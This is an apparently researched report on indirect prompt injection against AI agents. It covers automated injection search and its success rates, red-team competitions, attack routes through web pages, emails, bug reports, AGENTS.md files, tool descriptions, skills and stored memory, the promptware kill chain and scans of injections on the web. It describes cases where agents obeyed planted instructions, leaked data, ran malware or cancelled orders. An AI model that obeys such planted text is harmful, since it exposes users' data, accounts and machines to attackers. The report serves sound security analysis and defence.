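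It wouldn't be surprising if they did, though, because a business can add the buttons in an afternoon and loses nothing if most assistants ignore them. A criminal pays for a tool that may not work and spends time that could go into ordinary phishing. But criminals could do more harm. A planted recommendation may lead to a poor purchase or bad advice, while a single successful theft from a company mailbox could expose thousands of private messages.

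### Have hosts removed the tools?

There appear to be no public reports of a host removing any of these tools. CiteMET is distributed through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers download shared code. An independent website that tracks npm packages still listed it in June 2026, four months after Microsoft's study, although such sites can keep listing a package after it has been removed. Yesilyurt's link generator, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, was still online in April, and his original article was still online in November.

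The only visible change was to Microsoft's post, which named both the CiteMET package and the link generator in March 2026 but only the package by September. Microsoft gave no reason for the change.

Removing the package would probably achieve little, because websites that have already copied the code would keep their buttons, and anyone can write such a link by hand. The companies that run the assistants have more influence, because they decide whether a prompt from a link can change the memory without the user's approval. Copilot users can already view and delete its saved memories, but this helps only users who think to check them.

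Proofpoint reports no takedown of the criminal generators either. Experience with criminal chatbots suggests that closing one generator wouldn't end the trade. The creator of the best-known chatbot shut it down in August 2023, after it drew attention from the press and the police. According to Rapid7, copycats were still selling services under its name in 2026, and the ones that analysts examined shared no code with the original.

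## Can software find working injections by itself?

Software can find working injections by itself, though its success depends heavily on the model behind the agent. In tests published in June 2026, automated search hijacked a small open model in nearly half of attempts and GPT-5 in about one in twenty. Nobody has published tests of the criminal generators, so experiments like these are the best available evidence of what such software could do.

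### Two ways to search

An automated search tries an injection on a model, changes the injection and tries again. The search method depends on what the attacker can see after each try.

White-box search uses the model's internals, so it requires a copy of the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. The software picks a response that would show the agent obeying the injection, then calculates which small changes to the planted text would make that response more likely. It changes individual tokens without regard to meaning, so the result often includes gibberish.

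Reply-based search, or black-box search, only requires sending text to an agent and observing what it does. As in PyRIT, a second language model writes and revises the attacks. A third model usually scores the attempts so the search can drop the unpromising ones. The resulting attacks read like ordinary prose. Outsiders have to use this method on GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't publish its weights.

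### The Hofer experiment

Hofer and colleagues compared the two methods in AgentDojo's simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace. They chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each environment and combined them:

5 × 4 × 4 = 80 task pairs

The targets were GPT-5 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. GPT-5 also wrote the injections for the reply-based search. Each method had a single-task version, which developed an injection for one known pair, and a universal version, which searched for wording that would work across many tasks.

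| Search method | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-based, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| Reply-based, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| Internals-based, single-task | 23.0% | Under 1%, using injections developed on open models |
| Internals-based, universal | 24.1% | Under 1%, using injections developed on open models |

Surprisingly, the method with less information did better, partly because the calculations from the model's internals hardly helped. In two of the environments, replacing those calculations with random changes raised the success rate from about 25% to about 33%. Internals-based search was also slower, taking almost 22 hours on a high-end graphics processor for a universal search, compared with 2.4 hours for the reply-based version. It might have done better with much more computation.

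Success also depended on the environment. Without search, a plain request worked about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in the bank, but almost never in the office or the travel agency. Search raised the Slack success rate to about 67%.

Gemma3-4B resisted internals-based search better than Qwen3-4B, but it also completed fewer of the user's tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. The team lacked suitable software to run the reply-based search on it.

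GPT-5 often avoided the injections by asking the user a question instead of acting. The injections that succeeded against it tended to resemble ordinary content, so a filter that looks for commanding language would probably miss them.

The search software's scoring model often reported success when an injection had failed. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 52.3% of its reported successes on Qwen3-4B and 29.4% on GPT-5. The rates in the table come from AgentDojo's checks, so they exclude these false successes. A criminal tool that relied on a similar scorer would overstate its results.

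### How 5% becomes 30%

The universal reply-based injections succeeded in 4.7% of runs on GPT-5, but they succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. Hofer and colleagues describe the second figure as success within four attempts, which seems too high. Four independent tries at 5% would give

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

Dropping the assumption of independence doesn't help, because four tries at 4.7% could succeed on at most 18.8% of the pairs, even if every success fell on a different pair.

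An "attempt" here is a whole search. The team ran four searches for each pair, each producing one injection, and tested each injection six times because an agent may respond differently to the same text. That made 24 runs per pair. Of all runs, 4.7% succeeded, and 30% of pairs had at least one success.

80 × 24 = 1,920 runs, of which 4.7% is about 90 successes

These 90 successes fell on 24 of the 80 pairs, where about one run in six succeeded. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, more than two-thirds of the pairs would have had at least one. The single-task injections had almost the same average success rate, 4.5%, but succeeded on only about 14% of the pairs, where they worked in roughly a third of runs.

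The 5% figure is more relevant to a criminal who sends one email to a stranger's agent. The 30% applies to an attacker who can try several injections repeatedly on the same task. Neither figure is a forecast for real inboxes, where the attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask the agent to do.

### When the attacking model refuses

Reply-based search needs a language model that will write attacks, and safety training makes some models refuse. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of searches ended with an empty result or a refusal. The model sometimes wrote injections that openly warned the target not to trust them. Changes to the set-up cut these failures to about 23%, so a determined team could partly overcome the refusals. Safety training on commercial models also doesn't stop an attacker who runs an open model privately.

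The attacking model's ability mattered even more. When the team replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker, the success rate of universal injections rose from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. The gain was much smaller for single-task injections, from 36.6% to 44.6% against Qwen3-4B. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attacker as much as a robust target, and results from an old attacker can go out of date even if the target never changes.

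### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied human attackers on a larger scale. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded.

The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply, which is a stricter test than AgentDojo's. But participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely have this information.

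Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. As with GPT-5, the share of tasks that proved vulnerable was higher than the success rate per attempt. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, co-wrote the report. Participants saw only anonymised model names, so they couldn't easily favour or single out a particular company. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, although most models faced a similar number of attackers.

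*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported on an earlier competition in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and got every model to commit every type of violation they were aiming for. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models failed on nearly all the targeted behaviours within ten tries. Opus 4.5 later resisted attacks in 24 scenarios, which is an encouraging sign of progress, but the scenarios were different and it faced only about 12,000 attempts.

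### Why models differ so much

Hofer and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions and using tools are also easier to hijack. Their two small models fit this pattern, since Qwen3-4B was both more useful and more vulnerable than Gemma3-4B, but GPT-5 doesn't, because it was the most capable of the three and by far the hardest to attack.

The competition tested more models and showed little relationship between a model's capability and how often attacks on it succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak negative correlation that could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models were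 harder to attack. They conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

The two results are compatible. A very small model may not be skilled enough to carry out an attacker's instructions. Among models that can, the developer's training probably explains most of the difference between them.

The same fixed attacks can succeed far more often against one model than another. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted instructions in cloud system logs, which some agents read to diagnose faults. When the agents had permission to make repairs, the share of runs in which they carried out the planted command exactly as written ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama still did so in 30% of runs after being told not to carry out fixes. Each model had 160 runs per condition, so the 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

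Small gaps between models are less reliable. The competition's organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. An automated attacker can also work better against some models because of its training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution when using Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, to compare models, partly because Gray Swan trained it against Claude models.

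### Do injections carry over?

Injections often carried over to new tasks. Hofer and colleagues developed the universal injections on 18 task pairs from the office, bank and Slack environments and kept the travel agency environment for a final test. On Qwen3-4B, the reply-based injections worked almost as well in the travel agency as on the tasks used to develop them. On GPT-5, they worked on new combinations of tasks in the familiar environments, but their success rate in the travel agency was 0%.

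Internals-based injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B carried over less well to the seven other models the team tried. They succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team didn't test whether the reply-based injections transferred between models, though they might do better because they are ordinary prose rather than gibberish tuned to one model.

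The competition helps fill this gap because people wrote the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a large open model, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5, but far more often on weaker models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks therefore seem to transfer easily from robust models to weaker ones, but rarely in the other direction. Participants could adapt a successful attack for other models, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer.

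Hofer and colleagues also cite as support 95 attacks on Qwen from the competition that failed on every closed model. This is weak evidence, because the organisers released those 95 from a larger collection, apparently for that very reason, so the set can't show how often attacks on Qwen fail elsewhere. The replayed attacks are better evidence of that.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Newer models have superseded GPT-5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out in November. The 5% figure was measured on an old target, but the attacker was also weaker than today's.

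OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models, rewarding the attacker for causing failures and the defenders for resisting while completing their original tasks. In a replica of the competition, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI didn't report how many attempts each side made, so some of the gap could come from GPT-Red trying more times. The result still shows that software can find many injections that people miss.

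Few outsiders could build something similar to GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps internal. OpenAI used as much computing power to train it as in some of its largest training runs of this type. OpenAI also has information that outsiders lack. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an earlier attacker that could read the target's private reasoning after each try. That attacker found an email that made a browser agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

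OpenAI then trained its newer models against GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, a figure that excludes instructions hidden in emails or web pages. On OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% and the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%, according to Bao Yilong (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

Independent researchers have also found a wide gap between newer models. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared its own attacker with three others. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, the attackers that could run on all of AgentDojo broke between 43% and 84% of the scenarios using similar amounts of compute. AgentDojo's standard attack alone broke 10.4%. A scenario counted as broken if any attempt succeeded, so these figures aren't comparable with the 45.2% figure for Qwen3-4B, which counts individual runs.

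Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack. The standard attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and the attackers that ran on all 97 raised this to only 5 or 6, with up to several hundred attempts per scenario. However, AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write its attacks, and a stronger model might have found more. The test also left out the most robust frontier models because of the cost. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, so a low success rate doesn't mean a model is immune.

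### What this means for a ready-made kit

Buyers of ready-made payloads usually don't know which model the victim's agent uses. Payloads developed on a small open model would probably work on agents built on similar models and mostly fail on the strongest commercial ones. Payloads that work on a robust model are harder to find, but they would be more dangerous because they could also work on many weaker models.

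Ready-made payloads may also go out of date quickly because automated attackers tend to reuse the same techniques. Damianakis and Psounis found that one technique appeared in over 99% of one attacker's successes. A developer who obtains a few samples can train a model to resist that technique. OpenAI reports that one class of direct injection succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents still running on older models would remain exposed.

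A kit that included the search software could keep producing new payloads, but the buyer would need somewhere to test them. A criminal who emails a payload to a victim's agent may learn nothing if it fails, because the agent reports to the victim. Testing on a copy can solve this problem if the copy is close enough to the real agent. OpenAI demonstrated this on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. It gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a closely matched simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. An outsider could practise on a widely sold assistant by opening an account, but would find it much harder to reproduce a company's private agent with its own tools and permissions.

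## Through which content do injections reach agents, and what can follow?

A payload has no effect until an agent reads it, which can happen through web pages, messages and documents, the material that coding agents work from, the descriptions of an agent's own tools, or an agent's memory. Most of the evidence on these routes comes from security researchers who attacked real products to show that such attacks were possible. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, few of which involved a real victim.

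| Route | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | What makes it dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Site owners, advertisers, people who post comments | While searching or browsing | Access to the user's logged-in accounts or to the computer itself |
| Emails, invitations and documents | Anyone with the user's address, or who can share a file | When a request leads it to search the mailbox, calendar or files | Access to private data and any way of sending it out |
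| Code and instruction files | Contributors, people who report bugs, sometimes websites | At the start of a session, or while fixing a bug | Power to run commands as the developer |
| Tool descriptions and add-ons | Whoever publishes the tool | As soon as the tool is connected | Access to the conversation and to other tools |
| Stored memory | The agent, prompted by anything it reads | In later conversations | Power to save memories without asking |

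### Web pages

An attacker doesn't need to own a website to plant instructions on it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes injections from content owners, users and platform operators. In HashJack, an attack that the security company Cato Networks published in November 2025, the payload was in the link and not on the page, so a site's good reputation was no protection.

The harm a malicious web page can do has grown with agents' permissions. In June 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page could make Bing's chat leak the user's data, a flaw that Microsoft fixed. In a second demonstration, in October 2024, he used a web page to make Claude, which was operating a computer, run malware that connected the machine to an attacker's server. The second attack was possible because Claude could run programs.

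A browser agent that shares the user's logins can do serious damage without running any programs. Lasso Security showed in 2025 that text in a GitHub bug report could make Perplexity's Comet browser steal data from the user's Gmail and send phishing messages. Ordinary browsers prevent one website from reading another's data, but an agent that can open both sites can get around this barrier by reading the data on one and typing it into the other.

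### Emails, invitations and documents

EchoLeak, the best-known case of injection by email, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. Aim Labs, a security research team, found that a single crafted email could make Copilot leak any data in its context, which is the text the model was processing at the time.

Aim's researchers called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability because the recipient didn't have to follow a link or open an attachment. Copilot still had to retrieve the email. Brodt and colleagues class EchoLeak with attacks that lie dormant until a search brings them up. An employee could have set off the attack by asking Copilot a harmless question, but one who never used Copilot would have been safe.

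Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded both a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injections and Copilot's handling of suspicious links. Willison considered the attack an extended version of a leak that researchers had already found in a dozen products, and another case of the lethal trifecta.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 when it published the flaw in June as CVE-2025-32711. Customers didn't have to do anything, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* also cites Microsoft's assurance that attackers had not accessed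 sensitive user data. Microsoft is best able to check this, but it also has the most to lose if it is false. EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral's title calls a "real-world" exploit, affected a real product but isn't known to have been used in an attack.

The patch fixed one product, and researchers soon found similar leaks in others. In December 2025 Noma Security showed that sharing a document or a calendar invitation was enough to make Google's Gemini Enterprise leak company data. In August of that year, other researchers had used an invitation to make Google Assistant operate smart-home devices and secretly stream video of the user over Zoom. Summarizing the week's meetings is harmless in itself, but the attack was dangerous because the same assistant could also control the house and the camera.

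Sensible restrictions failed in two further cases. Salesforce's Agentforce could send data only to approved web domains, but one of them had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The payload arrived through a website contact form, which strangers could fill in. Notion AI asked users to approve its edits, but PromptArmor found that it saved them before the user answered, so the data could already have leaked by then.

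### Bug reports and instruction files

Coding agents are attractive targets because they can run commands and often have access to passwords and keys. Seven of the 21 attacks from 2025 and January 2026 in Brodt and colleagues' collection targeted them. Coding agents also read a lot of text by strangers, since anyone can report a bug in a public project. The security company Trail of Bits used such a report to make GitHub Copilot add a back door to a program, and the change was subtle enough to pass human review.

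In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described an attack that the company calls "agentjacking". It exploits Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Sentry accepts reports from anyone with a site's reporting key, which is public by design, so an attacker can file a fake report containing instructions. When a developer asks an agent to fix recent errors, the agent may mistake the planted instructions for Sentry's own advice and run the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

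Tenet identified 2,388 organisations with exposed keys. Agents at more than 100 companies ran its test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. An exposed key lets an outsider file a fake report, but the organisation may not have an agent that reads Sentry, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a success rate.

There are no known victims in the usual sense. HackRead's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet describes the work as controlled testing and that the agents ran a package Tenet controlled. But the result is more worrying than a laboratory test because some of the agents belonged to real companies. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when told to ignore such instructions.

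Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem on 3 June. Like David C, Tenet doubts that anyone can fix the underlying weakness in the models, and it argues that the attack can now be caught only in the running agent. Tenet has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells security for autonomous agents. Sentry's customers can also let the agent read error reports but require approval before it installs software.

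Instruction files are a more direct route for injections because agents are supposed to obey them. Developers use them to set project rules, such as how to run tests. AGENTS.md is the common format, and Claude Code has also read it since September 2026 if it doesn't find its own CLAUDE.md file, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Following these files is safe as long as only trusted people can write to the folder where the agent starts.

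In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a planted AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file mixed ordinary-looking engineering notes with an instruction to install a known malicious package. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped the installation before any code ran. Unlike almost all the other cases here, this one seems to have been an actual attempt at crime.

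Nobody knows how the file got into the customer's Downloads folder. Forever showed that a website can save such a file there without a click, but David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, points out that this doesn't establish what happened to the customer. He also cites tests by the news site BleepingComputer, in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notification, while Brave asked first. For the attack to work, the user must then start an agent in the Downloads folder, which people do to tidy it up or to work on something they have just downloaded.

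Forever ran the attacker's file on OpenAI's Codex on an isolated machine, and the attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. For Claude Code it wrote a different file, which leaked a login token in about half of its tests. Forever found Claude harder to fool, but the two rates can't be fairly compared because the files had different goals. The package in the original attack belongs to a campaign that delivers Windows malware, but the planted file used a Mac command, so it is unclear what the attacker would have gained.

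Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Elsewhere, the same post gives that figure for companies whose employees use coding assistants at all, which is a much weaker claim. KIberblick notes that nobody has independently checked the company's figures and that the post also serves as advertising.

Forever believes OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents worked as designed. That seems too generous, since a vendor could still decide that an agent shouldn't follow instruction files in a folder that any website can write to.

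### Tool descriptions and add-ons

An agent chooses between its tools by reading their descriptions, which usually come with the system message. If a stranger wrote a tool, its description therefore reaches the agent alongside the developer's instructions, before the user has asked for anything. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The owner of an MCP server, the program that provides the tools, can change a description after the user has approved the tool.

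Trail of Bits demonstrated in April 2025 that a malicious MCP server could steal a user's conversation history. The attack applied to agents that use MCP in general, so no single vendor could fix it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that an agent can't distinguish such a server from a legitimate one. The survey lists the attack among three "production incidents", but describes what a malicious server could do and names no victim.

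An add-on can be dangerous even if it contains no code. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, accepts "skills", files of written instructions for particular jobs. Within days of Cowork's launch in January 2026, PromptArmor showed that a malicious skill could make the agent send the user's files to an attacker. People who would never install a stranger's program might well accept a document with tips on formatting reports.

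Agents can also get malware from registries, where they look up software by name. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI tools through their documentation. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found unclaimed software names in these files on 120 domains. A criminal who claimed one of the names could supply malware to any agent that followed the reference. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reported that the researchers got agents at Fortune 500 companies to run their code this way.

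This attack doesn't require a planted instruction. The website's owner may have written the reference in good faith and let it go out of date, so a detector that looks for suspicious wording would find nothing. Site owners can remove dead references, and companies can restrict their agents to packages that someone has already checked.

Browser extensions can also manipulate an agent without planting text for it to read. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security, which found that any other extension in the browser could trigger one of Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks and make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This isn't strictly prompt injection either, but it depends on the same permissions. Manifold raised the severity rating from high to critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

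### Stored memory

A payload in an email works only when the agent retrieves that email, but one in the agent's memory can affect every later conversation, whatever the user asks about. Attackers can plant a payload there without direct access to the memory, because the agent may itself save the instruction after reading a page or a file.

In September 2024, Rehberger showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep sending the user's conversations to an attacker. OpenAI updated its Mac app to close the channel used to send the data, and there are no known victims. The following month, Rehberger planted a memory that made ChatGPT check a web page for new instructions, so an attacker could change the goal without injecting anything again.

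Attacks were still possible after one channel was closed. In January 2026 the security company Radware published ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that began with an email or a file, used ChatGPT's memory to persist and could spread to other users. Microsoft's study of companies planting recommendations in assistants' memory is still the best evidence that anyone exploits memory outside research.

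Memory also makes an attack hard to investigate. Chu describes an agent that reads a document during a routine search and, weeks later, behaves differently because of it in an unrelated session. Nothing looks unusual at either point, so the user would have little reason to connect the two. If the agent had asked before saving the memory, the user might have noticed it while the document was still open.

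Researchers have studied injection through an agent's memory less than the other routes. Chu cites an attack, MINJA, that achieved 98.2% "injection success" using only ordinary queries to the agent. That figure measures how often the attacker got a malicious record into memory, not how often the record later caused harm. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that build up over several sessions, so developers have no standard way to tell whether their defences against memory attacks are improving.

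### Is injection the first stage of a longer attack?

Brodt and colleagues, who include the security technologist Bruce Schneier, think the term "prompt injection" makes these attacks sound too simple. They propose "promptware", meaning prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

1. The payload gets into the text that the model reads.
2. It overcomes the model's training or instructions to refuse.
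3. It gets the model to reveal which data and tools are available.
4. It persists, in memory or in stored content.
5. It fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. It spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. It does the intended harm, such as stealing data or money.

The idea comes from the "kill chain" that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to describe break-ins to computer networks. It is useful in practice because defenders can interrupt an attack at any stage, for example by stopping the agent from saving memories. Brodt and colleagues offer the list as an aid to thinking, and they accept that attackers can skip or combine stages.

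They also argue that attacks are becoming more elaborate. In their collection, none of the three attacks from 2023 covered four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. That makes 22 attacks with four or more stages, although the paper's abstract gives "at least twenty-one". No attack covered more than five stages.

The count depends on a generous definition of a stage. EchoLeak is counted as having four stages even though it took only one email, partly because an email waiting in a mailbox counts as persistence. If persistence required more than leaving a message or document where the agent might find it, five of the 22 attacks would drop to three stages, leaving 17 in the count. The trend may also reflect researchers' choices more than criminals' behavior. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and a researcher who wants attention in 2026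 has to show more than a chatbot ignoring its instructions.

The main objection to the promptware account is that attackers outside research rarely seem to go this far. Google found that malicious injections on the public web were increasing but mostly unsophisticated, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. The phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed used its injection only to make an assistant vouch for the email.

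The examples of financial loss don't show long chains either. In November 2024 someone won $47,000 by talking Freysa, an AI agent in a public contest, into releasing the money it guarded. Brodt and colleagues count three stages in that attack. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) mentions agents manipulated into selling cars for a dollar or sending cryptocurrency to an attacker. The car buyer typed the request directly to the dealer's chatbot, so nobody hijacked an agent that someone else was using. The paper's example of stolen cryptocurrency is a trading bot called aixbt, which lost about $100,000. That loss sounds more like an ordinary break-in than a prompt injection, because a news report in the paper's reference list attributes it to a hacker who had gained access to the bot's dashboard.

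The AGENTS.md case is better evidence for the promptware account. Besides the instruction to install malware, the planted file included a change to Codex's settings that would have taken effect in later sessions in any folder, so the attacker was evidently planning beyond a single action. But once the malware was running, the attacker would no longer have needed the agent. Brodt and colleagues see the same pattern in their collection, where only two of the 36 attacks kept control of the agent through prompts alone. Others that ran code on the machine switched to conventional malware.

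So the account is a better guide to what researchers can do than to what criminals usually do. It still helps anyone deciding what a coding agent may do, because an attacker can use an agent that can run commands to start an ordinary intrusion. For an assistant that can only search a mailbox and answer questions, a single leak like EchoLeak is the more realistic danger.

### Can an injection spread by itself?

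An injection can spread by itself if the agent that follows it also passes it on. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated this with a worm called Morris II. An infected email assistant copied the payload into its outgoing mail, where other people's assistants could read it and do the same. In later demonstrations, payloads spread between cooperating agents and through code repositories.

All of these were experiments by researchers. There appears to be no public report of a self-spreading injection infecting real users' agents.

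One likely reason is arithmetic. A worm keeps growing only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. Suppose an infected assistant writes to 100 people, and take the same invented rates as for the criminal's email campaign, with 5% of recipients having an agent that can both read and send mail and 0.3% of those agents obeying the payload:

100 × 0.05 × 0.003 = 0.015 new infections

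At that rate it would take about 67 infected agents to infect one more, and the worm would soon die out. The position is much worse inside a company that gives all its staff the same assistant. If all 100 recipients have one, the worm grows as soon as more than 1% of the assistants obey:

100 × 1 × 0.01 = 1 new infection

The real rate could be well above 1%, because a payload that has just worked on one assistant has a good chance of working on an identical one. Morris II also needs assistants that send mail without approval. If employees have to approve each message, the worm can spread only when someone misses the extra text.

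## How often are injections found in the wild, and do they succeed?

Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and most are pranks or attempts to keep AI companies from copying a site. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the best independent count, found them on about one page in 124,000. When the researchers gave such pages to language models to summarise, the models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. None of the main studies up to December 2026 identifies anyone who lost money or data to a planted instruction.

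It takes different evidence to show that someone attempted an injection, that an agent obeyed it, and that it caused harm. For example, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes a website with a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. The paper reports only the attempt, which anyone can confirm by reading the page's code. A researcher would need the agent's logs or a test to show that an agent obeyed, and a payment record or a victim to show harm.

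### Mostly pranks and defences

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of injections. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). More than half of the 27,860 matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

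Site operators planted about 81% of these, on only 179 hosts. Most of the rest were in material such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and about 2% were in user comments and posts.

To learn more about motives, the team added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. An injection could have more than one purpose:

- 8,894 were meant to disrupt AI systems, nearly all by making them produce nonsense.
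- 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text.
- 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for instance on sign-up forms.
- 1,521 promoted a product, person or website.
- 13 were meant to steal secrets or reveal a system's private instructions.

A count of injections can overstate the number of attacks, because some injections are defensive. For example, a forum may hide a line of text to catch bots, and that line works in the same way as a criminal's payload.

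In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google described a similar mixture. The company also used Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Software first searched for known phrases, then Google's Gemini model judged whether the text seemed out of place, and people reviewed the results.

Google found many pranks, along with attempts to manipulate search results and to turn AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Some injections were harmless, such as a site owner's note asking AI tools to include useful context in their summaries. A few were meant to steal data or delete files on a user's computer, but these mostly looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

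Both scans have large blind spots. Common Crawl leaves out sites that require a login or forbid crawling, including most social media, and it doesn't cover private email or documents. Both teams started from known phrases, so they could miss unusual wording. The independent team could also miss injections in images and in languages other than English. A website can also show its payload only to AI agents and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, a clean page.

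The scans are more likely to miss serious attacks than pranks, because careful criminals have much more reason than pranksters to use unusual wording and hide from crawlers. Serious attacks therefore probably make up a somewhat larger share of injections in the wild than in the scan results.

### Is the number rising?

Google repeated its scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the totals, so the increase is hard to interpret. The difference could easily be chance if the count rose from 25 to 33, but not if it rose from 2,500 to 3,300.

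Google reported a rise in "detections" but didn't give a separate figure for websites, so even a large rise might be the work of a few people. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that one wording appeared on 548 pages of a single host, so one site owner can add hundreds of detections by editing a page template.

Injections also stay online for a long time. The independent team checked the affected pages in the Internet Archive, and of those with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. A single snapshot therefore includes many old injections.

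Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work. The forecast is reasonable, but the 32% figure adds little support without the totals.

### Attempts with a criminal purpose

Some planted instructions are clearly part of a scam. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported what it believes was the first observed attempt to deceive an AI system that reviews adverts. A web page advertised "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and included hidden text meant to make the reviewer approve the advert.

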